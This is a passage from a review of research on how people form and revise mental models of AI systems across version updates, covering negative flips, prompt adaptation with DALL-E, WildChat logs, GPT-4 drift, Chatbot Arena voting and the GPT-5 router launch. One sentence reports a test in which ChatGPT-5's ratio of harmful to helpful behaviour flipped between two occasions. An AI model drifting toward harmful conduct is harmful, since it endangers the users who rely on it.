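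A developer could instead explain the change to users, but Bansal and colleagues doubt this is always practical. Updates may come too often for busy experts to keep retraining, and the difference between two versions may be too complicated to summarize clearly.

### Backward compatibility in language models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*, out of the same concern that users must revise their mental models with every update. They compared versions of several open models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, on tasks such as school mathematics and summarizing conversations. For each version they trained an adapter, a small addition that fits the model to one task. They then counted negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

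To reduce negative flips, the researchers trained a further adapter for the new version. For each piece of text, the adapter learned to match the new version if it already predicted that piece correctly, and the old version if it didn't. This cut negative flips by up to 40%. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses the same problem in models trained on people's preferences.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that it matters how a model is wrong, since users may have found ways to cope with its mistakes. For example, a user may know that a model always leaves the last item off a list and add it by hand. If the next version leaves out a different item each time, the fix stops working, even if the number of incomplete lists is the same. The compatibility score doesn't reflect this change because it only counts cases the old version got right.

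*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) shows that negative flips still occur. The paper compares old and new versions of small open models, mostly within the same family, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. One question was how much a teacher earns in a week from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the right answer, $7,425. The newer Qwen3 gave $2,925, which is what the teacher would earn from 13 classes instead of 33. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of those, or at least 8%.

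Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which answers an update would spoil, so that software could send those questions back to the old version. The new version's confidence in its answer was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped. No signal worked best in every case, and most require access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have.

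Published flip rates need care because researchers divide by different totals. For the 100 answers above, Echterhoff and colleagues would divide the 8 new failures by all 100 cases and get 8%. Sheng and Lu would divide by the 80 old successes and get 10%, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. Chance can also produce flips. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly every time it is asked, a second run will repeat only about 90% of the first run's successes, which could look like the effect of an update even though nothing had changed. Sheng and Lu avoid this by making each model always choose its most probable next piece of text, but people normally use chatbots with the randomness left on.

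Developers can use these comparisons of language models to count the cases that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong. That count alone doesn't show how much users lose, which also depends on which answers they had stopped checking and how soon they notice the change.

### Whether people notice an unannounced change

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice when the model changes. Their system was a face recognition search, rather than a language model, for identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War. A user submits a portrait, gets a ranked list of similar faces, and decides whether any of them show the same person.

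In the experiment, 252 people each did eight searches. For each search, the website randomly picked one of two Microsoft models, one from 2017 and one from 2021, without telling the participant which. In the researchers' own tests, the 2021 model found 76% of the true matches, compared with 54% for the 2017 model. The 2021 model also returned fewer results, an average of 20 compared with 378. The researchers slowed down some searches to see whether people would mistake a change in speed for a change of model.

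After each search from the second on, participants judged whether the model was the same as last time. They were right in 48.9% of the 1,764 comparisons, about the rate expected from guessing. They reported a change 57.0% of the time when the model had changed and 61.6% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, but participants were inclined to report a change whether or not there was one.

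The screen displayed the number of results for both searches, which should have been a strong clue. Yet neither this number nor the speed was clearly related to people's answers. One likely reason is that nearly every search used a different photograph, so a participant who got 20 results after getting 400 could attribute the drop to the new face. Chatbot users who rarely repeat a question have the same problem.

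According to Mohanty and colleagues, participants judged whether the model had changed mainly by how accurate it seemed. The evidence for this is less clear than it looks. In their results, a larger difference in perceived accuracy makes people more likely to report a change, but in describing their statistical methods they interpret the same coefficient the opposite way. Participants could also see their own accuracy ratings when they compared the two searches, and may have used them to justify a guess.

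People responded to the better model even without knowing it was there. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the new model's accuracy at 33.6 on average and the old model's at 18.3. With the new model, they looked through about 12 fewer results, spent 17 seconds less on each search, and took slightly longer over each face they compared. They were also more likely to decide that two faces matched. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to any of this, except that people who believed it scrolled through about two more results.

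The new model did not make people much better at judging faces. They found 62.6% of the true matches in their search results with the new model and 56.1% with the old one, and about 81% of the matches they reported were right with either. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out true matches that the search failed to return, and the old model missed more of these. If we multiply the share of true matches each model returned by the share of those that people found, people found very roughly 48% of all true matches with the new model and 30% with the old one. The overall improvement may therefore have been substantial, though little of it came from the participants' own judgment.

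Telling people about a change did not give them an accurate idea of it either. In a second study, ten regular users of the real website, Civil War Photo Sleuth, could switch between models labelled old and new. Over two weeks, each investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. Some liked the short list of results, while one enjoyed the old model because the right face might be far down the page.

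Their explanations often conflicted. One user thought the old model used a wide range of features, from beards to foreheads, while another thought the new one was better with eyes, ears and mouths. One decided the new model read the writing on photographs. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time to return results. These users knew the old model well and knew there was a new one, but they had only their own photographs from which to work out how it differed.

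Neither study closely resembles an ordinary upgrade. In the experiment, the model could change after every search, so participants had no time to form firm expectations of one version before using the other. Someone who had used a single version for months might notice a difference that they missed. The experiment is better evidence about single impressions, such as one odd answer, which seem nearly useless for telling whether a model has changed.

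### The same picture, an older and a newer model

People can adapt to a model without knowing which one they have. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this adaptation helps. In December 2023, they asked people recruited online to reproduce one of 15 pictures by describing it to an image generator. Each participant had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who completed the task earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8.

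The researchers randomly gave each person OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had or that there were others. After exclusions, 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts remained.

Image generators, like language models, can give different outputs for the same prompt, so the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. A score of 1 means the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

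People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference in average score between the easiest and hardest targets was about 14 times as large.

People with DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the difference grew as they went on. The share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra words probably described more of the picture. These longer prompts are an example of prompt adaptation.

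### Exchanging the prompts

A higher score with DALL-E 3 could come from the better model or from the better prompts that people wrote for it. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. Because they did this months after the experiment, they generated new images for every combination so that changes OpenAI had made in the meantime would not distort the comparison. The table gives the average similarity for each combination, compared with DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 2.

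| Prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model added 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Writing prompts for the new model added another 0.0079, or 48% (the percentages don't sum to 100 because of rounding). A user who moved to DALL-E 3 but kept writing prompts for DALL-E 2 would therefore get about half of the total gain.

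On the old model, the new prompts' advantage of 0.0020 was too small to distinguish from zero, presumably because DALL-E 2 could not use the extra detail. The split into halves therefore depends on changing the model first. If we change the prompts first, they account for 0.0020 and the model for 0.0144. More accurately, the new model alone added 0.0084, the new prompts alone added at most 0.0020, and the remaining 0.0060 required both.

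The prompts' share is also uncertain. It comes from comparing different groups of people, which is less precise than running the same prompts twice, the method used for the model's share. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a plausible range of about 0.001 to 0.015 for the 0.0079. The prompts' share was 45% with a different measure of similarity and 56% after adjusting for the difficulty of each picture. Any chance difference between the groups would affect all these estimates, because they use the same participants.

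People can't adapt their first prompt to a model they haven't seen, so prompt adaptation should increase with practice. The DALL-E 3 group's lead did grow by about 0.001 with each attempt, but Jahani and colleagues found no consistent difference between the models in how much people improved from their first attempt to their best.

### What people learned from ten attempts

Participants learned some things very quickly. The researchers had told them that the model remembered nothing from one prompt to the next, but many second prompts still referred back to the first, as if in a conversation, and scores dipped in both groups. From the third prompt on, people rarely made this mistake. They had ignored the instruction, or not understood it, until they saw a picture with half its contents missing.

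Chance also affected how people wrote their prompts. The researchers had generated many images from each prompt, so they could tell when a participant had happened to see an unusually good one. After seeing such an image, people kept more of the same wording and wrote slightly longer prompts. They couldn't have known that the next image from that prompt would probably be worse. Superstitions like those Norman found among calculator users could begin this way, when a user keeps a phrase because it happened to be in a prompt that produced a good image.

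However, sticking with one approach often made sense. The more successful participants generally refined their earlier prompts rather than starting again. After a poor result, a moderate change worked better than a complete rewrite or a minor correction.

Experience with similar tools did not help. People who said they often used generative AI or often wrote computer programs did somewhat worse, though not in every version of the analysis. This is weak evidence that experience does harm, because participants reported their own experience and the researchers tested many personal characteristics. But it suggests that people can't count on skills from other systems carrying over to a new one.

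### When software rewrites the prompt

By default, OpenAI's service had GPT-4 rewrite every DALL-E 3 prompt before the image generator received it. Jahani and colleagues left this feature on for one group. That group still did better than the people using DALL-E 2, but only by 0.0069, so the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the new model. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning of the prompt. That may well improve a picture for someone who only wants an attractive beach, but it hurts someone trying to copy a particular photograph.

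Participants didn't know that GPT-4 was rewriting their prompts. If someone asked for a red basket and GPT-4 added apples, they would probably have concluded that DALL-E 3 tends to add fruit, mistaking the harness's behavior for the model's.

The researchers could not switch the rewriting off completely for the main DALL-E 3 group. They began each prompt with a hidden instruction asking GPT-4 not to change it, but GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts, though usually less. The 58% figure therefore comes from comparing heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting. A model that received the users' exact words might have done better.

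### Whether better models call for more effort

Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how quality depends on the model and the user. Let θ be the model's capability, s the user's skill at writing prompts, and x the effort the user puts in. Quality is

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1 as effort increases, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the last. Effort also has a cost of k per unit, so a sensible user chooses x to make Q − kx as large as possible. As long as θs is greater than k, the best choice and the resulting quality are

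x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

A better model always raises Q*. The researchers also claim that it always raises x*, so that people put more effort into prompts for a more capable model. This second claim is wrong. The rate at which the best effort changes with capability is

dx*/dθ = (1 − ln(θs/k)) / (θ²s)

This is positive only while ln(θs/k) is below 1, that is, while θs is less than e times k, or about 2.72k. Beyond that point, a better model makes less effort worthwhile. With k = 0.1 and s = 1, the turning point is at θ = 0.27:

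| Capability θ | Best effort x* | Quality Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 3.22 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

With a very weak model, even a careful prompt achieves little, so the user soon gives up. With a somewhat better model, careful prompting improves the results, so the user tries harder. With a strong model, a short prompt produces most of what the user wants, and further work isn't worth the effort.

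The same thing happens to the share of the gain that comes from changing the prompts. When θ rises from 0.15 to 0.25, quality goes from 0.33 to 0.49 if the user's effort stays the same, and to 0.60 if the user adapts. When θ rises from 0.50 to 1.00, quality would go from 0.80 to 0.96 with the same effort, but the user puts in less effort and gets 0.90, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the extra 0.06 in quality.

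The researchers' proofs in the appendix contain the same result, although the researchers do not point it out. They express the effect of adapting prompts as k/(θ²s) · (1 − ln(θs/k)), which turns negative at exactly the same point. They then prove that this effect grows with the user's skill if effort is a small enough burden. But the proof requires θs to be more than e²k (about 7.39k), where the effect is already negative, so more skill only makes it less negative. The experiment did not find that skilled users gained more from adapting their prompts, and the formula gives no good reason to expect it.

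If prompt length is a rough measure of effort, the formula thus allows prompts to get either longer or shorter after an upgrade. The DALL-E 3 users wrote longer prompts, as people should when a model has just become good enough for added detail to improve the results. Developers' advice to shorten prompts for newer language models could be equally sound for models that have improved beyond that point.

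The formula assumes that more effort never lowers quality and that a better model never does worse with an old prompt. These assumptions did little harm with DALL-E, because the old prompts worked better on the new model than on the old one. But they can fail when an instruction corrects one version's particular weakness. For example, the formula can't account for the emphatic instruction to search that made a newer Claude model search too often.

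### Adapting to a model without having to unlearn another

The main limit of the DALL-E experiment is that different people used each model. The DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts that suited DALL-E 3, but they had no DALL-E 2 habits to unlearn. The experiment shows how much is gained when prompts fit the model, but not how long someone who has used the old model for a year would take to adapt, or whether they would adapt at all. To find that out, researchers would have to let people get used to one version, switch half of them to the next, and compare their prompts with those of newcomers. Bansal and colleagues did change a system that people had already learned, but their players only had to learn a rule about coloured boxes.

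Chat logs record real model changes, such as those of 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), but these users chose when to switch.

The even split between model and prompts may not hold for text or code. Detailed description helps when copying a picture, and a longer prompt can describe more of it. A programmer can instead let the model read the existing code, or correct the model over several turns, which the DALL-E participants could not do. *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025) reports a user study on writing code and concludes that prompting strategy deserves more emphasis than a better model. Productivity differed significantly with how people interacted with ChatGPT, even within the same GPT group. This supports the view that prompts matter, but it doesn't show how much of a new version's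 benefit people would get if they kept their old prompts.

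## Chat logs and blind votes across model versions

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the task and watched people for an hour or less. Logs from public chatbots record people working on their own tasks, sometimes for months, and some cover periods when a new model arrived.

### How quickly users settle on a wording

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno analyzed 139,535 chat sessions by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, which gave people access to OpenAI's models through a website and collected their chats with their consent. Many of the results cover only the 2,032 regular users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days.

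A person's messages differ mainly because their tasks differ, so the researchers had to separate how people ask from what they ask for. They used a version of the data that divides the first message of each session into the request, any background material, any role the user gives the model, and the leftover words. In "Please write a template email for school", the request is for the email and the leftover word is "please". One user began with polite sentences that included "please" and "I need", but by the fourth of seven sessions was typing only the request.

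The researchers used a language model to turn each wording into a list of numbers, and measured the distance between two lists, which is 0 for identical wordings. They counted a wording as new if it was more than 0.125 away from every type the user had tried before, and did the same for requests. After i sessions, the average regular user had tried about 0.645i + 0.898 kinds of request and 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450 kinds of wording:

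| Sessions | Kinds of request | Kinds of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Between the fifth and twentieth sessions, a typical user brought almost ten new kinds of task to the chatbot but only one or two new ways of asking. Each user's successive messages also became more alike over time. This trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the sessions, so it isn't a side effect of having more sessions to compare.

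Different users did not settle on the same wording. The average distance between two users stayed at about 0.156 regardless of how many sessions they had completed, while neighboring sessions of a single user were only 0.08 to 0.11 apart. If practice taught people the best way to address the model, we might expect their wording to become more alike. Perhaps many wordings work about equally well, or people stop looking once an answer is good enough. WildChat doesn't record whether users were satisfied, so we can't tell which.

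### Whether early phrases cause later ones

Zhu and colleagues also looked at 13 common words and phrases, such as "please", "can you" and "help". People who used one of them in their first five sessions later used it between 5.7 and 49.4 times as often as people who hadn't. For example, "please" appeared in 29% of its early users' later sessions and in 2.5% of everyone else's. For an arbitrary letter or a comma, the ratio was only a little over 2.

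The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that using a phrase early makes a person more likely to use it again. But some people say "please" to everyone. The researchers tried to allow for this with a regression that gives each user a personal tendency to use the phrase. However, whether someone said "please" in their first five sessions is also fixed for each person, so the regression can't separate the effect of those sessions from the person's existing habits.

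Stable differences in politeness between users could alone produce ratios of this size. Suppose that 15% of users put "please" in one message out of three, that everyone else puts it in one out of a hundred, and that nobody ever changes. About 17% of users would then say it in their first five sessions, as in the real data. Those users would say it in 25% of their later sessions and the others in 1.8%, a ratio of 14, compared with the real ratio of 11.5. In the DALL-E experiment, people who happened to get a good image kept more of their prompt, which is better evidence that early experience shapes wording.

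People whose first few sessions varied more in wording also went on using the site for longer. The researchers modeled the number of days a user had left, T, as

log T = β₀ + β₁d + noise

where d is the average distance between the wordings of the user's first few sessions. With four sessions, β₁ is 5.45, so a user whose d is 0.01 higher stays about 5.6% longer. Again, there is an explanation that doesn't involve learning. Someone with many uses for a chatbot will probably write more varied messages and also have more reasons to come back. WildChat also identifies users by their network address, so a person whose address changes looks like one who has quit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, but they still recommend that designers encourage new users to try different approaches.

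### The users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

WildChat added GPT-4 in October 2023, with the same interface as GPT-3.5, and 246 people had more than three sessions with each. Zhu and colleagues compared up to five of each person's last GPT-3.5 sessions with one another, and then with the same number of that person's first GPT-4 sessions. The last GPT-3.5 sessions tended to be nearly identical in wording. The distance between old and new sessions was typically 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as between sessions when people first start using a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users go back to exploring when they get a new model.

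Their measure shows that the wording changed, but not that people were exploring. Someone who starts every GPT-3.5 session with "Please can you" and every GPT-4 session with a bare command would show a large distance between the old and new sessions, despite only replacing one fixed habit with another. Someone who tries something different in each GPT-4 session could get the same score. To distinguish these two users, the researchers would need to compare the first GPT-4 sessions with one another, which they did not do.

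The compared sessions also differ in spacing. With five sessions on each side, two old sessions are on average two places apart in the user's history, while an old and a new session are on average five places apart. If wording drifts even slowly, some of the difference would appear without a new model. Splitting the histories of people who stayed with GPT-3.5 at an arbitrary point would show how much of the difference drift could explain.

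These users also chose to switch while the old model was still available. People who are curious about a new model may be more willing to try new phrasing, and they may have saved different tasks for it. The study found that wording depends on the task, most of all when people want emotional support. So we can't assume that users whose model changes without their consent would adjust as much.

A user's first message to GPT-4 would be especially informative. Users wrote it before seeing any of GPT-4's answers on the site, so a change in that message would have to come from something else, such as what they had heard about the model or the task they had in mind. By the fifth session, a change could also come from prompt adaptation. The study averages these sessions together.

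### Two versions of GPT-4

In 2023, many regular users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. OpenAI denied having degraded it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two frozen versions of GPT-4, one from March and one from June of that year, and found large differences:

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
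| Judged correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answered opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered multi-step questions through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Little of this was random variation. GPT-3.5, which the researchers also tested, changed 27% of its answers to the opinion questions between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, it changed only 2.8% of its answers in one case and 7.0% in the other.

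The results for code show that a model can improve at a task and still become harder to use. The June version wrote better programs, but although the prompt asked for code only, it added quotation marks around them that made them display neatly in a chat window. A person could delete the marks in a second, but a program that ran the code automatically would fail. On multi-step questions, formatting improved from March to June. In the researchers' example, the March version found the right answer but did not put it in the format that the search program expected.

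Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured behavior rather than capability. A model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime, and the March version scored well on the original test because every number in it was prime.

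Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 non-primes, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. This answers only part of the objection, because they drew the non-primes at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called all such numbers non-prime and everything else prime would score about 84% from the last digit alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this problem by leaving out numbers with factors below 30. The June score is easier to interpret, since that version called 99.7% of the numbers non-prime and half of them were non-prime.

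Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the distinction between capability and behavior is little comfort to someone who had learned to prompt GPT-4. Telling the March version to think step by step raised its score on the prime test from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its replies averaged four characters.

James Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. Developers still change models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 on two occasions, two months apart. The product's name was the same both times, but the ratio between harmful and helpful behavior had flipped.

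### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted at the time that GPT-4 had declined, and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. Testing this requires a model that doesn't change and people who judge it repeatedly without knowing which model it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found these conditions on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, so a flattering description can't influence the result as it did in the framing experiment.

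The researchers analyzed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only comparisons between two frozen versions, meaning models with published weights or dated versions that the developer had promised not to change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

They describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the quality an answer needs for the voter to accept it. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

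max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise chooses the better answer. Suppose the answers seem worth 5 and 7 points. A voter who needs 6 chooses the second answer. If the same voter later needs 8, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the second answer still seems better than the first. The vote could also change because the voter reads more closely and now sees only 3 and 5 points' worth of quality, or because the answers really have become worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call a voter pickier in either of the first two cases.

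To follow the same models over time, they gave each pair of models its own baseline and estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes. The share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appears in the raw votes, without a regression. The share went up in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of mid-2023 and 2024, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

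The average rise of 1.71 points a month mainly describes 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. The researchers' month-by-month estimates put the total rise from May 2023 to August 2024 at 17.8 points, whereas 1.71 points a month would give about 26 over those 15 months. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The ranking of the models held steady in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). If voters had become careless, that share should have drifted toward one half. The share did fall in 2023, by as much as 9.4 points, but that estimate comes from few votes on a small set of early models.

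### Whether the voters changed

To find out whether something other than the voters had changed, Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes and with extra controls:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| All, allowing for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
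| Easy single-message prompts in English | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that many people sent | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| All, within periods between major changes to the website | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| All, within periods between any changes to the website | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
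| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

Changes to the website are a poor explanation for the rise. The share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the 11 major updates, the same as on dates when nothing major had changed. Changes in how developers ran the models may have contributed a little, because a frozen version can still get new hidden instructions or a new limit on answer length. Only 8 of the 40 models checked gave answers of stable length, and the rise was smaller but still clear for those 8.

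The possibility that prompts became harder is more difficult to rule out. The public data contain no prompts or answers, only labels such as the language and whether the task needs specialist knowledge. Looking only at prompts that many people sent comes closest to holding the questions constant, but the standard error is 0.96, so the result is compatible with no rise. The labels also don't show whether a question is about recent events. A model frozen in 2023 has no information about a film released in 2024, so its answers to people's current questions get worse even if the model and the voters' standards stay the same.

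But within the same month, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely than others to reject both answers, which outdated models can't easily explain. Easy prompts, which depend less on new knowledge, also showed most of the rise. Together, the tests make it likely that voters became harder to please, though perhaps by somewhat less than 1.71 points a month.

Among the 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, each voter's verdicts became harsher over time, so the change does not seem to come only from harsher people joining the site. However, the researchers identify voters by network address, so a "voter" may be a family or an office, and one person may count as several. Voters who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better AI systems elsewhere.

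It isn't clear how much the better models caused this. Meeting a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next one. The share of "both are bad" votes rose 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived but fell 1.3 points when one version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived. The average quality of the models on the site rose so steadily that its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

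Across the whole site, models improved and voters became harsher, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

A developer who watches only its own model's ratings could easily conclude that the model is getting worse when users are actually rating more harshly. Of the 18 frozen models with the most data, 17 appeared to get worse even though they hadn't changed. When the researchers used votes on other models to estimate how harshly users rated each month, and subtracted that effect, the average apparent decline shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers could make the same correction by keeping a few old versions in their surveys.

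The data end in August 2024, before models that reason at length before answering became common, so voters' standards may since have risen faster or leveled off. The votes also don't show whether people demanded more or read more closely. Users who read more closely have learned where a model goes wrong, which helps them decide which answers to check, but those who only demand more may be no better at spotting its mistakes.

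### One name for several models

Arena's voters learned the models' names after each vote, but in August 2025 many ChatGPT users could not tell which model had answered them. On 7 August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT. These included GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

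GPT-5 was a group of models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models.

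OpenAI wanted GPT-5's router to spare people from choosing a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. But the menu also let users keep track of what each model was good at. Suppose the reasoning model solves 90% of hard problems and the fast model 50%, and the router sends 70% of hard problems to the reasoning model. Users then get right answers to 78% of hard problems, but unless they can see which model answered, they can't tell which answers came from the fast model and need checking.

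If the router in this example stops working and everything goes to the fast model, the success rate drops to 50% and users see no sign of a change. Something like this seems to have happened at the launch. Altman said that the router had broken for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Many users thought that GPT-5 was a single model, according to Goldman, so they would naturally have blamed the model for the router's failure. The hidden rewriting of DALL-E prompts made the same kind of mistake easy to make.

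OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers within 24 hours, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly*. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman also promised to adjust the router, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to ask for the reasoning model. Later that month, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. ChatGPT also began showing which model had written an answer when users hovered over the "Regenerate" button, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*.

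In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch a conversation to another model for a single message if the subject was sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In December, OpenAI made the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, the default for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and stopped automatically sending their harder questions to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By March 2026, automatic switching for subscribers to the larger plans had become an option in a settings menu, according to an OpenAI note copied in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

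The launch shows how a product can make it hard for users to learn about the models inside it, but it doesn't show how much of the anger was due to the router. Many people missed GPT-4o because they had treated it as a friend or a therapist. William Falcon, the head of an AI company, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. His explanation would fit the Arena results, since people whose standards keep rising may be disappointed by a modest improvement. Zhu and colleagues mention users whose usual prompts worked less well with GPT-5, but their logs end more than a year before its release.

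### What users expected

None of these records contains a prediction, so researchers can only infer users' beliefs. An Arena vote shows what a person was willing to accept, not what they expected. Someone who correctly predicted that two old models would fail at a task might vote "both are bad", and so might someone who was surprised by the failures, even though only the first person had a good mental model of the systems.

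A website could collect this missing information by occasionally asking people how likely an answer is to be right before they see it. Zhu and colleagues suggest using logs to find people with settled habits and then interviewing them about their reasons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment in which people use either a stronger or a weaker AI system and then rate the same saved answers. Participants would rate answers again later to test whether any difference between the two groups lasts.

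## Experience and delegation: usage records and timed trials

Practice might teach people what to hand over to an AI system and how closely to check the work. Chat logs show little of this, because people who ask a chatbot a question normally read the answer whether they trust it or not. People who use an agent, an AI system that uses tools to act for its user, have to choose how closely to supervise it. A programmer who gives Claude Code a task can approve each command before Claude runs it, or let Claude work and look at the outcome.

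### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.

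The two trends are compatible because they reflect a change in how people supervise. Suppose Claude is about to delete the wrong folder. A newcomer who approves every step sees the command first and refuses it. Someone who has switched approvals off has to notice the mistake and stop Claude while it is working. Both users catch the same error, but only stopping Claude while it is working counts as an interruption.

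A rough calculation shows whether this change could explain the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt m percent of turns when they approve each step and a percent when they don't, however experienced they are. If we treat the shares of sessions as shares of turns, then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5

0.6m + 0.4a = 9

This gives m = 1 and a = 21, so people would have to interrupt about one in five of the turns they had approved in advance and only one in a hundred of the others. That is possible, since Claude can work for longer when nobody has to approve anything, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something else contributed. Anthropic says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people eventually changing the setting.

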